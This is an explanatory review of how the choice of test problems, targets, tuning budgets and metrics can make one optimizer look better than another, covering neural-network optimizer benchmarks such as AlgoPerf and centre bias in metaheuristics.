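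The remedy in the table's last row is warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from a low value, here over the first 1,000 steps. With warmup, Nesterov beats AdamW on both networks. An author who proposed an AdamW-like method and tested it on the altered network without warmup could truthfully report an error 42% below Nesterov's.

Dahl and colleagues found a more extreme case when they added extra batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, to a 200-layer ResNet. On the standard version, Nesterov reached an error of 20.9% and AdamW 26.3%. With the extra layers, AdamW still reached 27.2%, while Nesterov failed to train at any learning rate they tried. The curvature at the start exceeded 10 billion, and warmup alone did not help. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, brought Nesterov back to 20.9%. The extra layers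 had slightly helped Nesterov on a 50-layer network, so a researcher who tested only the smaller network would have drawn the opposite conclusion about them.

In their third experiment, Dahl and colleagues found that changing the network changed the size of a gap between optimizers but not their order. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have two common versions that differ in where they place a normalization step. The researchers trained both on translation, drawing 100 random settings per optimizer, and scored the results with BLEU, where higher is better. Nesterov trailed AdamW by 2.0 points on the newer version and by 4.5 on the original. Shampoo, which multiplies gradients by matrices, lost only 0.3 points between the versions but trailed AdamW on both.

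Dahl and colleagues add that popular test problems are unusually easy to train on, because networks that are easy to train become popular. Comparisons on standard networks therefore tend to miss the instability seen in these experiments.

### Five favorable papers from one table

The complete table of results from the AlgoPerf competition can be used to test the effects of selective reporting. The organizers timed how long each entry took to reach a set validation score on eight workloads, with limited tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the times as fractions of each workload's time budget. Eleven entries competed under these rules, including a baseline built on NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum. Distributed Shampoo, a version of Shampoo for several processors, won overall.

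These are the times for the baseline and the five entries that were fastest, or tied for fastest, on at least one workload. A dash means the entry did not reliably reach the target, and bold marks the best time.

| Workload | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Amos | CASPR Adaptive | Schedule-Free AdamW | Generalized Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks | 0.94 | **0.65** | – | – | 0.67 | 0.83 |
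| MRI reconstruction | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.33 | **0.13** | **0.13** | 0.18 |
| Images, ResNet | – | – | – | – | – | **0.97** |
| Images, ViT | 0.91 | **0.43** | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | **0.71** | – | 0.92 | – |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | **0.57** | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Molecules (graph network) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 | **0.12** | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | **0.33** | 0.63 |

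(The competition's rules voided a few of these times, for instance when an entry failed on a modified version of the workload. None of the voided times was the fastest.)

The five entries work differently. Amos is an Adam-style optimizer that adapts its weight decay. CASPR Adaptive and Shampoo use matrices to rescale gradients. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the parameters over time, which makes a falling learning-rate schedule unnecessary. Generalized Adam can become AdamW, NAdamW or SGD depending on its settings. That flexibility may explain its success on ResNet, since SGD with momentum often does well on such networks. However, Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest only that the other entries may have been tuned over less suitable settings than those used to fix the target.

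Suppose that each of the five teams had run these workloads privately and published only the ones on which nothing beat its own method.

| Author's method | Workloads in the paper | Workloads left out |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | ad clicks, ViT | ResNet (missed the target); MRI, both speech workloads, molecules, translation (a rival was faster) |
| Amos | Conformer, DeepSpeech | ad clicks, ResNet (missed the target); MRI, molecules (slower than the baseline); ViT, translation (a rival was faster) |
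| CASPR Adaptive | molecules, MRI | ad clicks (stopped with an error); ResNet, Conformer (missed the target); DeepSpeech (slower than the baseline); ViT, translation (a rival was faster) |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | translation, MRI | ResNet (missed the target); Conformer, DeepSpeech (slower than the baseline); ad clicks, ViT, molecules (a rival was faster) |
| Generalized Adam | ResNet | Conformer (missed the target); DeepSpeech (slower than the baseline); ad clicks, MRI, ViT, molecules, translation (a rival was faster) |

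All five papers would contain correct measurements, and several would have a natural theme. The Amos paper could be framed as a study of speech recognition. The Generalized Adam paper would have just one workload, but that is ImageNet with a ResNet, one of the best-known tests in the field, and the paper could truthfully report that ten other entries failed to train it reliably. In the subset test, five of the eleven entries, or 45%, can come first on a single workload, and the other six cannot come first on any.

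All five teams entered their methods in a competition that tested every entry on every workload, although the Generalized Adam and Distributed Shampoo teams included people who co-wrote the paper reporting the results.

Selection is even easier when authors need to beat only a baseline, as is usually the case. Amos was faster than the NAdamW baseline on four workloads: ViT, translation and both speech tasks. On those four it took about 21% less time on average (the geometric mean of the time ratios, from the rounded figures above). Over all eight workloads, Kasimbeg and colleagues put its average gain at 1.5%, even though they assumed that runs that missed a target would have reached it just after the cutoff. Distributed Shampoo beat the baseline without such selection, on all seven workloads that either optimizer trained reliably, with an average gain of 28% over all eight.

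Some of these wins also depend on small details of the model. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran six variants of the workloads, each with a small change to the model and its own target. On MRI reconstruction, CASPR Adaptive and Schedule-Free AdamW had each needed 0.13 of the budget. With a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), CASPR Adaptive needed 0.15 and Schedule-Free AdamW 0.41. Amos had failed on the original ResNet, but with a different starting scale for batch normalization it reached the target in 0.55 of the budget, while Generalized Adam needed 0.88. The ResNet variant's target was slightly easier (an error of 23.5% instead of 22.6%), which may account for part of that change.

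### Run length and batch size in language models

Even among language models, which use similar networks trained on similar text, the best optimizer depends on how long training lasts. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text relative to the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and tuned each optimizer separately for the smaller models.

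Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of training data. At eight times, SOAP and Kron, which also multiply gradients by matrices, did better. At 16 times, SOAP beat Muon on models of 130 million and 300 million parameters, and NAdamW also beat Muon on the smaller model. Wen and colleagues conjecture that SOAP and Kron gain on long runs because, like Adam and unlike Muon, they keep a running record of squared gradients. An author could therefore favor Muon by choosing short runs or SOAP by choosing long ones, and could defend either choice because developers train real models in both ways.

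To express an optimizer's advantage, Wen and colleagues first fitted a curve for AdamW's loss as a function of the amount of training data $D$, for each model size:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

The speedup is the amount of data AdamW would need to reach another optimizer's loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 40% more data. The best optimizers reached about 1.4 on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with Muon and AdamW scored almost the same on ordinary language tests, averaging 66.98 and 67.15. Model size therefore matters too, and a paper that tests only small models will tend to show a larger gain.

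Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their curves to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. I give this prediction little weight because the fit uses 16 runs on models no larger than 1.2 billion parameters, and because Kimi K2's developers chose a variant of Muon for a far larger model.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking on much the same question. They trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix, which adds to AdamW a second, much slower running average of past gradients, performed best overall. On the 720-million-parameter models, AdEMAMix and MARS, an Adam variant that reduces the noise in the gradients, led by a clear margin. Pagliardini co-invented AdEMAMix, so the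 comparison was not fully neutral, although the team published its code and settings.

Their results depended heavily on the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each step. A small batch gives a noisy gradient. Lion and Signum use only the sign of each number in their update, and noise can easily flip a sign. Both did poorly on a 124-million-parameter model with batches of 16,000 tokens and improved greatly with larger batches. MARS also did poorly with the small batches but came second, behind AdEMAMix, at 262,000 tokens. On the 720-million-parameter models, Lion and Signum again fell behind AdamW, even with larger batches.

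Run length mattered here too. With the smallest batches, a version of Muon with added weight decay did best in the shortest runs, but AdEMAMix overtook it as training went on. On the 720-million-parameter models, SOAP beat AdamW up to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and lost to it on longer runs. Wen and colleagues found instead that SOAP grew stronger with more data.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Muon largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively on batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, where noise reduction helps most, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Hardware probably explains this difference. Wen and colleagues had 128 specialized chips, which only large batches keep busy, while Semenov and colleagues appear to have used one to eight graphics processors for most experiments. Batch size can't be the whole explanation,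 since MARS also beat Muon when Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per batch. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to tuning. They had found that higher learning rates worked better, and they had tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network. This is one side's account of the dispute, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation "initial".

Some changes to the training problem barely affect how optimizers rank. Semenov and colleagues found almost the same ranking at 210 million parameters as at 124 million. The ranking also stayed largely the same when they switched to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. After they had retuned the optimizers for a long run, doubling its length did not change the ranking. Testing on two similar model sizes therefore reveals little more than testing on one.

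Larger differences between networks have more effect on which optimizer is best. In *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 23 optimizers on two kinds of image classifier and a small language model. Plain SGD collapsed on the language model, whereas a close relative of it beat AdamW on the standard ResNets of Dahl and colleagues. Muon and MARS performed well across the networks and were less sensitive to the learning rate than Adam. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark for language-model training, tests whether an optimizer's advantage on short texts carries over to long ones and to other architectures. It measures running time and memory as well as model quality.

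### One setting for many workloads

An optimizer's rank also depends on whether its users can tune it afresh for every workload. Dahl and colleagues measured how much is lost when they can't. They drew a set $H$ of 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four training algorithms and ran every setting on eight workloads. If $\text{val}(w,h)$ is the validation error of setting $h$ on workload $w$, and $\text{val}_H(w)$ is the lowest error that any of the 100 settings achieved there, the loss is

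$$\Phi(H) = \min_{h\in H}\;\max_{w}\;\left|\frac{\text{val}(w,h)-\text{val}_H(w)}{\text{val}_H(w)}\right|$$

The formula takes each setting's largest shortfall on any workload, then selects the setting with the smallest one. This value was at least 0.169 for all four algorithms, so even the most versatile setting was at least 16.9% worse than the best available one on some workload.

In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, Kasimbeg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 settings each for four optimizers on nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the workload's time budget by the time the run took to reach the target, so higher scores are better. For runs that missed the target, they estimated the time needed and gave a score of zero if it was more than twice the budget. One of the four optimizers, single-worker DiLoCo, takes a series of AdamW steps and then one larger step in their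 combined direction.

| Optimizer | Average score, one setting for all workloads | Average score, best setting for each workload | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon wins easily if each workload gets its own hyperparameter setting, but NAdamW wins narrowly if all nine must share one. The ranges the settings were drawn from may explain some of this difference. AdEMAMix's learning rates spanned a factor of 10,000 and DiLoCo's only a factor of about three, so many more of DiLoCo's 100 settings had a chance of being reasonable.

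Good optimizer settings can differ even between similar workloads. NAdamW's best learning rates for the two speech-recognition networks barely overlapped, even though both train on the same recordings.

How good AdEMAMix looks depends on which workloads it is tested on. With a single setting for all nine workloads, it reached the language-modeling target in 0.27 of the time budget. An entry that amounted to well-tuned AdamW needed 0.38 and the NAdamW baseline 0.43, and only one version of Schedule-Free AdamW matched AdEMAMix. An author who tested only language modeling, as Semenov and colleagues did, would have good reason to recommend it. Over all nine workloads, however, AdEMAMix ranked 12th of 13 entries. It reached only two other targets, MRI reconstruction and molecules, and was slower than the baseline on both.

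The well-tuned AdamW entry, which ranked second, was a version of AdEMAMix. Its slow average was meant to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the feature that distinguishes AdEMAMix from AdamW was barely active.

The low rank of the real AdEMAMix also depends on where the organizers set the targets. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix reached seven of the nine and rose from 12th place to second.

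## Do authors of published papers choose problems that favour their own method?

Authors seem to choose problems that favour their own method often enough to distort the literature, though probably seldom on purpose. There is strong evidence that they have the opportunity, since many mediocre methods look good on some selection of problems. There is also fairly good evidence that it happens in practice. New methods look better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests by other people, and where researchers have separated the causes, the choice of datasets explains much of the gap. Most of this evidence comes from bioinformatics and black-box optimization, and much less from neural-network training. There is hardly any evidence about intent either way.

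### Few problems, and different ones in each paper

Papers that introduce a method tend to use few test problems. The original papers on Adam and its relatives did, and forecasting papers still do. This alone doesn't imply selection, but it looks more suspicious when a large standard collection exists and a paper uses only part of it without giving a reason.

Dau and colleagues quote three papers that tested on only part of their archive of time series. One reports results on 22 datasets, another reports a gain on 5 of 11, and the third uses 48 "small-scale" datasets out of 85. These examples are weaker evidence of cherry-picking than they seem. The third paper at least gives a criterion, size, though it doesn't defend it. The second reports no gain on the other six datasets, which would be odd if the datasets had been picked for wins.

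From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers tried to prevent partial testing by asking anyone who wanted the data to promise, informally, to test on every dataset. Some researchers tested on only a few anyway. By 2018 the archive had about 850 citations, and Dau and colleagues estimate that perhaps twice as many papers used some of its data without acknowledging it. They blame carelessness for most of these omissions, but speculate in a footnote that some authors may have left out the citation to avoid drawing attention to a broken promise.

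Authors have even more freedom when they make the test problems themselves. According to Dau and colleagues, the vast majority of papers in the first decade of time series research used only one dataset, an artificial one that the authors had created themselves. LaTorre, Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research*, make a similar complaint about black-box optimization, where many authors put together their own test bed, usually from well-known artificial functions.

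Dehghani and colleagues coined "rigging the lottery" for two fields in which authors choose much more than the datasets. One is recommender systems, which predict the films or products that a user will want. Researchers have made little use of the data from the field's famous shared task, the Netflix Prize, as a benchmark since. Its popular datasets, such as MovieLens and Amazon's product reviews, generally have no agreed test split, metric or procedure. Some authors hold out a random part of the data for testing, and others hold out the most recent part. A random split, unlike a split by date, lets a model learn from purchases that a user made after the ones it has to predict.

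Metrics vary too, and Dehghani and colleagues point to a case in which the same methods swap places when the metric changes. To see how this can happen, suppose that each user has ten held-out items and that two systems recommend 20 items to everyone. System A finds exactly one of the ten for every user. System B finds all ten for half of the users and none for the other half. An author could defend using either the hit ratio, which is the share of users who get at least one correct recommendation, or recall, which is the share of held-out items that a system finds. A wins on hit ratio, 100% to 50%, and B wins on recall, 50% to 10%.

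The other field is reinforcement learning on Atari video games, where hundreds of papers share a collection of games but not the rules:

| Choice | Some papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 49 | 57 |
| End of a training episode | when the game is over | in some games, when the player loses a life |
| Tuning | on the whole collection | separately for each game |
| Evaluation | every 200,000 frames | every million frames |

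The games are also deterministic, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Researchers have added randomness to prevent this, but in inconsistent ways.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that in such conditions researchers tend, "potentially unknowingly", to find a setup that fits their model. That is plausible, but they document the variety of setups and don't show that any team chose 49 games, or the lost-life rule, because it helped. Finding out whether authors' choices favour their own methods requires comparing those methods again under different conditions.

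### What happens when other people repeat the comparison

New methods nearly always outperform existing ones in the papers that introduce them. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, by Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), includes a survey in which authors often reported that their new method was better than existing ones and never that it was worse. But journal editors rarely want a method that performs worse, so the published results would look much the same if every author had chosen test problems without knowing which method they favoured.

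Later comparisons of the same methods are more informative. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, looked at methods for cleaning up the raw data from a microarray, a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 positions. They took pairs of an older and a newer method. For each pair, they noted which one won in the paper that introduced the newer method and which one won in later papers by people who had invented neither. Some of the 27 papers contained several experiments, so they counted in two ways, with ties as half a win:

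| What they counted | Newer method wins in the paper that introduced it | Newer method wins in later, neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Experiments within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win half of the comparisons. About two thirds of their lead over 50% disappears in neutral comparisons, however the wins are counted. The remaining third suggests that newer methods are, on average, somewhat better.

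Buchka and colleagues present the survey as an illustration. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected new methods to do worse in them. The researchers could not calculate margins of error because the comparisons overlap so much. Some of the later papers classed as neutral were arguably not, because they introduced a third method. The researchers who wrote them may have most wanted to beat the newest rival, which would make the newer method of each pair look worse than it is.

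The survey also can't separate the choice of datasets from unequal tuning or from luck. Luck matters because journals filter what they publish. Suppose many researchers test their methods honestly on a few datasets each, and only those whose methods win publish. Lucky methods are then overrepresented in print, and their advantage shrinks when they are tested again, although nobody chose a dataset for its result.

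Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, came closer to isolating the effect of the datasets. For each of two tasks, they took two methods and reproduced each paper's results with its original code. Then they evaluated each method using the other paper's datasets, competing methods and measures of success. They also exchanged these components one at a time to see which mattered. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design, mainly because of the datasets.

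One of the tasks was to sort cancer patients into disease subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. The PINSPlus team tested its method on 34 datasets from a public cancer archive, and the NEMO team used ten. All ten cancer types are also among the 34, but the two teams prepared the data differently and probably used different versions. The PINSPlus team compared its method with three others, and the NEMO team compared its own with nine. Only one competitor appeared in both papers, and the teams ran it with different settings.

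Neither team explained its choice of cancer types, but neither appears to have cherry-picked them. The 34 datasets were nearly all that were available at the time, and the NEMO team had added its method to its own earlier benchmark, which it had intended to be neutral. Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise and field of application may explain some of the lost performance, alongside the authors' interest in the outcome.

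Four methods are too few to estimate how common the problem is. They may also be better than average, because most candidate papers were left out for lack of public, working code, and researchers who publish their code may be more careful than others.

For neural networks, Schmidt and colleagues re-tested fifteen popular optimizers on the same eight problems. These ranged from an artificial function that runs in less than a minute to a network that learns to predict the next character in *War and Peace*. They combined four tuning budgets with four learning-rate schedules, repeated each optimizer's best setting with ten random seeds and compared the final results on test data. The version they published in 2021 included 53,760 training runs.

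No optimizer did best on every problem. SGD with Nesterov momentum often beat Adam on image classification, and RMSProp, an older method related to Adam, did best at predicting text. Adam still performed well, and the newer methods, several of them variants of Adam, did not significantly and consistently beat it. The differences between optimizers were surprisingly similar in size to the differences Schmidt and colleagues got by re-tuning one optimizer or rerunning it with new seeds.

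Papers that introduce a variant of Adam usually present it as an improvement, so this result suggests that many of those improvements were small or limited to certain problems. It doesn't show that the inventors chose problems that favoured their methods. Schmidt and colleagues used their own set of eight problems, and the newer optimizers may still win on the ones their inventors used. The eight include no transformers and nothing as large as ImageNet, where some newer methods might have done better. The rankings also depended on the ranges from which they drew hyperparameters.

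More recent tests of optimizers have had mixed results. In AlgoPerf, Distributed Shampoo beat the baseline across varied workloads. AdEMAMix won a language-model study co-written by one of AdEMAMix's inventors, but it missed most of the targets outside language modelling. Slightly easier targets would have put it near the top.

In machine learning more widely, *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that criticised evaluations and finds that claimed advances often disappear under closer scrutiny. Recommender systems again did badly, with a well-tuned older method outperforming all the newer ones in two re-examinations. Many of these cases result from weak baselines or differences between implementations, so they aren't evidence of biased problem choice. The paper also reports that a decade of reusing popular test sets, such as those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,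 has led to little or no overfitting.

### Optimizers that look in the middle

Black-box optimization offers the clearest example of methods that suit their test problems too well. Many algorithms in this field are metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods often inspired by animals or physics. Typically, a population of candidate points moves around a box of allowed values and drifts towards the points with the lowest function values found so far. One widely used set of classic test functions is flawed because most of its functions have their lowest point at or very near zero, the centre of the box.

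Some metaheuristics contain a step that pulls points towards zero, for example by multiplying their coordinates by a number between zero and one. If that number is 1/2, thirty such steps divide a point's distance from zero by about a billion, whatever function the algorithm is minimising. If the function's lowest point is at zero, the algorithm appears to be very good at finding it.

Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 methods for this centre bias. Kůdela ran each method on 13 classic functions with 30 variables, then moved every function by 10% of the width of its box and ran the methods again. A sound method should do about equally well both times, so the ratio of its error after the move to its error before should be close to 1. Kůdela called a method biased if the geometric mean of this ratio over the 13 functions exceeded 10, and 47 methods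 were biased by this criterion.

The table compares the errors of the Runge Kutta Optimizer (RKO), from 2021, with those of LSHADE, the basis of many of the best recent competition entries. RKO's mean ratio was about 74,000. "Solved" means an error of at most 10⁻⁸.

| Function | LSHADE, original | RKO, original | LSHADE, moved | RKO, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | solved | 11.0 | 29.9 |
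| Schwefel 2.21 | 0.005 | solved | 0.004 | 2.54 |
| Ackley | 0.0000002 | solved | 0.0000003 | 2.86 |
| Griewank | solved | solved | solved | 0.0125 |

RKO beat LSHADE on six of the 13 original functions, tied on four and lost on three. After the move, it lost on all 13. An author who used only the original functions could truthfully present RKO as the better method.

Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, repeated the test in November on 330 metaheuristics from two software libraries. Of the methods with valid results, they flagged 45.8% on functions of five variables and 47.5% on functions of ten. Many of the 330 are variants of one another, but the share hardly changed when they counted each basic method once. Neither collection is a random sample of the literature, though a fluke is unlikely when roughly half the methods in both are biased.

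They also cite a condition that shows which update rules depend on the location of the optimum. Suppose a method calculates each new point from old ones by

$$x_{\text{new}}=\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_k c_k\,(x_{a_k}-x_{b_k})$$

where $w_i$ and $c_k$ are weights and $a_k$ and $b_k$ pick out pairs of old points. If someone moves the whole problem by a vector $s$, all the old points move by $s$ and the differences in the second sum stay the same. The new point therefore moves by $s\sum_i w_i$. The search proceeds in the same way on both problems only if the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Halving a point's coordinates corresponds to a single weight of 1/2, so it breaks the condition.

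Centre bias can mislead people who use these methods for practical work. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) tested Harris Hawks Optimization, one of the methods Kůdela had flagged. It would have been the first choice based on centred functions of 30 variables. It came last on the same functions after they were moved and rotated, and finished in the lower half of the ranking on three engineering problems. Studies of building design often recommend it and similar methods based on results on centred functions.

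Researchers proposing these methods mostly inherited the classic functions from their field, so centre bias resembles the benchmark lottery at least as much as cherry-picking. But LaTorre and colleagues list benchmarks from 2005 onwards that move the optimum away from the centre, and the earliest biased method that Kůdela found dates from 2012, so all 47 methods could have been tested in a way that would have exposed the problem.

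The choice among the better benchmarks also affects how algorithms rank. *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter* (Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska, 2023) compares 73 algorithms, the oldest from the 1960s, on four problem sets from the yearly CEC competition. The 2020 set has fewer problems than the 2011, 2014 and 2017 sets and allows an algorithm to evaluate each function many more times. Almost all the algorithms that did best on the 2020 set had moderate or poor results on the older sets, including the real-world problems from 2011.

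An author whose method needs many evaluations could therefore test it on the 2020 set and correctly call that set the most recent, while an author with a quicker method could prefer the 2017 set because it has more problems. Piotrowski and colleagues ran every algorithm with its inventors' settings and warn that tuning might change the results. Their study adds to the evidence that authors can choose a set that favours their method, but it did not examine which set they pick or why.

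### Why intent is hard to prove

Dau and colleagues consider it "essentially impossible" for outsiders to know whether a team chose its datasets before or after seeing the results. Even when a selection favours the new method, the authors may have had reasons other than making the method look good, and several such reasons are sound.

Limited computing time is the most obvious innocent reason to test on only a few problems. One run of the character-prediction problem that Schmidt and colleagues used takes about five and a half hours on an older graphics processor, so tuning a single optimizer with 75 runs would take about 17 days, not counting baselines. Schmidt and colleagues add that nobody who invents an optimizer can be expected to compare it with every earlier one. A small research group that stops after four problems may have run out of time.

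Reviewers also influence what authors report. Dehghani and colleagues note that nearly every researcher will at some point read in a review that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset" or that its results do not set a record. Requests for standard datasets make cherry-picking harder by narrowing an author's choice, but demands for record results encourage it, because a paper that reports some losses may be rejected. Buchka and colleagues argue that the expectation of a method that wins everywhere "engenders malpractice", and ask editors and reviewers to be more tolerant of mixed results. Some conferences on language processing have told reviewers not to reject papers just because they don't set a record.

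Buchka and colleagues suggest that authors may also test a method on familiar kinds of data from their own field, where it works, without realising that it would do worse elsewhere.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that a bias can develop without anyone intending it. A language model wrote and modified optimizers, and a program ran each candidate on test functions and kept the ones that scored best. In 20 runs, the lowest points of the test functions were at or near the centre. In another 20, the program moved them to a random place for every test. Each run produced 200 candidates, and the language model received the same instructions in both groups.

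When Xu and colleagues checked the final optimizers on functions of ten variables, 5 of the 20 from the centred runs were biased, and none of the 20 from the shifted runs were. Biased optimizers had been the best so far at some point in six centred runs and three shifted ones. Unbiased optimizers soon overtook all three in the shifted runs, but five of the six in the centred runs remained the best to the end. The samples are small, and the difference between the final optimizers is not statistically significant after correction for having tested two problem sizes. Still, the experiment shows how bias could arise in published methods, since a researcher who tries many versions of a method on centred functions and keeps the best is selecting in much the same way, and may never notice the shortcut.

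Kůdela quotes an abstract that also suggests inventors can be unaware of their own method's bias. In it, the inventors of RKO criticise earlier methods for, among other things, "biased verification methods on easy problems". They would hardly have raised this if they had known how much their own results depended on the optimum being at the centre of the search box.

Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse once someone has published a warning. In 2019, critics described the defect of the Grey Wolf Optimizer, an influential method from 2014, but researchers still include it in comparisons on functions that hide the defect. These early warnings may have had little effect because each concerned a single method. According to Kůdela's employer, Brno University of Technology, Kůdela knew of two earlier cases in which someone had pointed out a discrepancy in one publication, but was the first to recognise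 a systemic error. One group of three researchers accounts for 20 of the 47 biased methods, but that could be because they reused the same ingredients and test functions.

To prove that authors hid unfavourable results, an investigator would need a dated record of the experiments they ran, which is unlikely to be public. When Nießl and colleagues looked for papers to re-test, most authors had not released working code even for their published results.

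## What else can favour a method once the problems are fixed?

Two authors who train the same networks on the same data can still disagree about which optimizer is best, because each also decides when training counts as finished, how to measure the time or computation it takes, how thoroughly to tune each optimizer, which code to run and how to combine the results. Researchers have measured how much each of these choices can affect the comparison.

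### When training counts as finished

Error curves often cross during training, so which run looks better can depend on when the runs are compared. Dahl and colleagues show two Adam runs on the same ImageNet classifier that ended with validation errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. One run led for most of training, but the other overtook it near the end. The curves still crossed several times when Dahl and colleagues plotted only the lowest error each run had reached so far. They therefore recommend setting a target error in advance and timing how long each run takes to reach it.

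Many crossings come from the learning-rate schedule. Most optimizers work best if the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, and their error drops quickly when it does. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps its learning rate constant. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with six other optimizers on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Schedule-Free AdamW had the lowest error at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500. The other six then lowered their learning rates over the last 6,000 steps, and all overtook it. On a set of molecules, it again led for most of the run but finished last.

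An author who stopped the plot at step 25,000 could present Schedule-Free AdamW as the best of the seven. That would be unfair to the other six, because anyone who planned to stop there would have lowered their learning rates earlier. The two AdamW configurations of Dahl and colleagues whose median errors differed by only 0.1 percentage points had the same hyperparameters, but one ran for 186,666 steps and the other for 233,333. Planning a shorter run therefore cut the number of steps by 20% with almost the same result. So if an author tunes a new optimizer for speed and copies the rival's result from a paper that aimed for the lowest error, the new optimizer could seem 20% faster even if the two were identical.

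A target removes some of this freedom, but someone still has to decide how hard it should be. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how this choice affects the ranking of the 13 entries in the 2026 AlgoPerf results by making all nine targets easier by the same percentage. Each entry had to use one hyperparameter setting for all nine workloads and received no credit for a workload if it narrowly missed the target. With targets 12% easier, which raises the permitted error of the ResNet classifier from 22.6% to 25.3%, a version of Muon rose from sixth place to first.

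The ranking had already changed at 10%. The scores in this table run from 0 to 1 and are higher for entries that reach many targets quickly. PyTorch and JAX are two software frameworks for training neural networks, and some methods have entries in both.

| Entry | Rank, standard targets | Rank, targets 10% easier | Score, standard | Score, 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, second version (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
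| Well-tuned AdamW (PyTorch) | 2 | 7 | 0.519 | 0.521 |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 4 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.493 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, second version (JAX) | 5 | 1 | 0.441 | 0.685 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 | 0.423 | 0.599 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 2 | 0.246 | 0.625 |

The well-tuned AdamW entry's score hardly changed, but it fell five places because other entries gained so much. Muon gained partly because of MRI reconstruction, where it missed the standard target but reached the easier one in 8% of the time budget. Users might prefer such a method if they need a good result quickly, but not if they need the best possible result.

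Easing every target by the same percentage helps more on some workloads than on others, so these figures do not show what a uniformly easier benchmark would look like. With targets 10% easier, the NAdamW baseline needed only about 5% of its original time to reach the target for ad-click prediction, but about 75% for language modeling.

Authors must also choose what to measure at the end, and two defensible measures can rank the same optimizers differently. When Bolatov and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, the best optimizer's training loss was only 1.8% below the worst's, but scores on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, ranged from 6.3 to 15.3 (lower is better). SOAP had the lowest loss but the fourth-best FID. On the molecules, Schedule-Free AdamW came last at predicting the data and first on a measure of how realistic the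 generated molecules were.

### Steps, operations or hours

Optimizers that multiply gradients by matrices tend to make more progress per step, but each step takes longer. Muon, for example, processes a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns (where $m \le n$) by repeating a calculation that takes about

$$2m^2n + m^3$$

arithmetic operations each time. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, that is three billion operations, and Muon usually repeats the calculation five times. AdamW needs roughly ten operations per parameter, or ten million in all. A comparison by training steps ignores this difference and so favors Muon.

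Muon's extra matrix calculation adds proportionally less time to each step when the batch is larger, because the gradient takes longer to calculate on a larger batch and the matrix calculation does not. This is one reason the slowdown varies between workloads. In the AlgoPerf results, a step of the JAX version of Muon took almost twice as long as a step of the NAdamW baseline when predicting ad clicks, but only 1% longer on the molecule workload.

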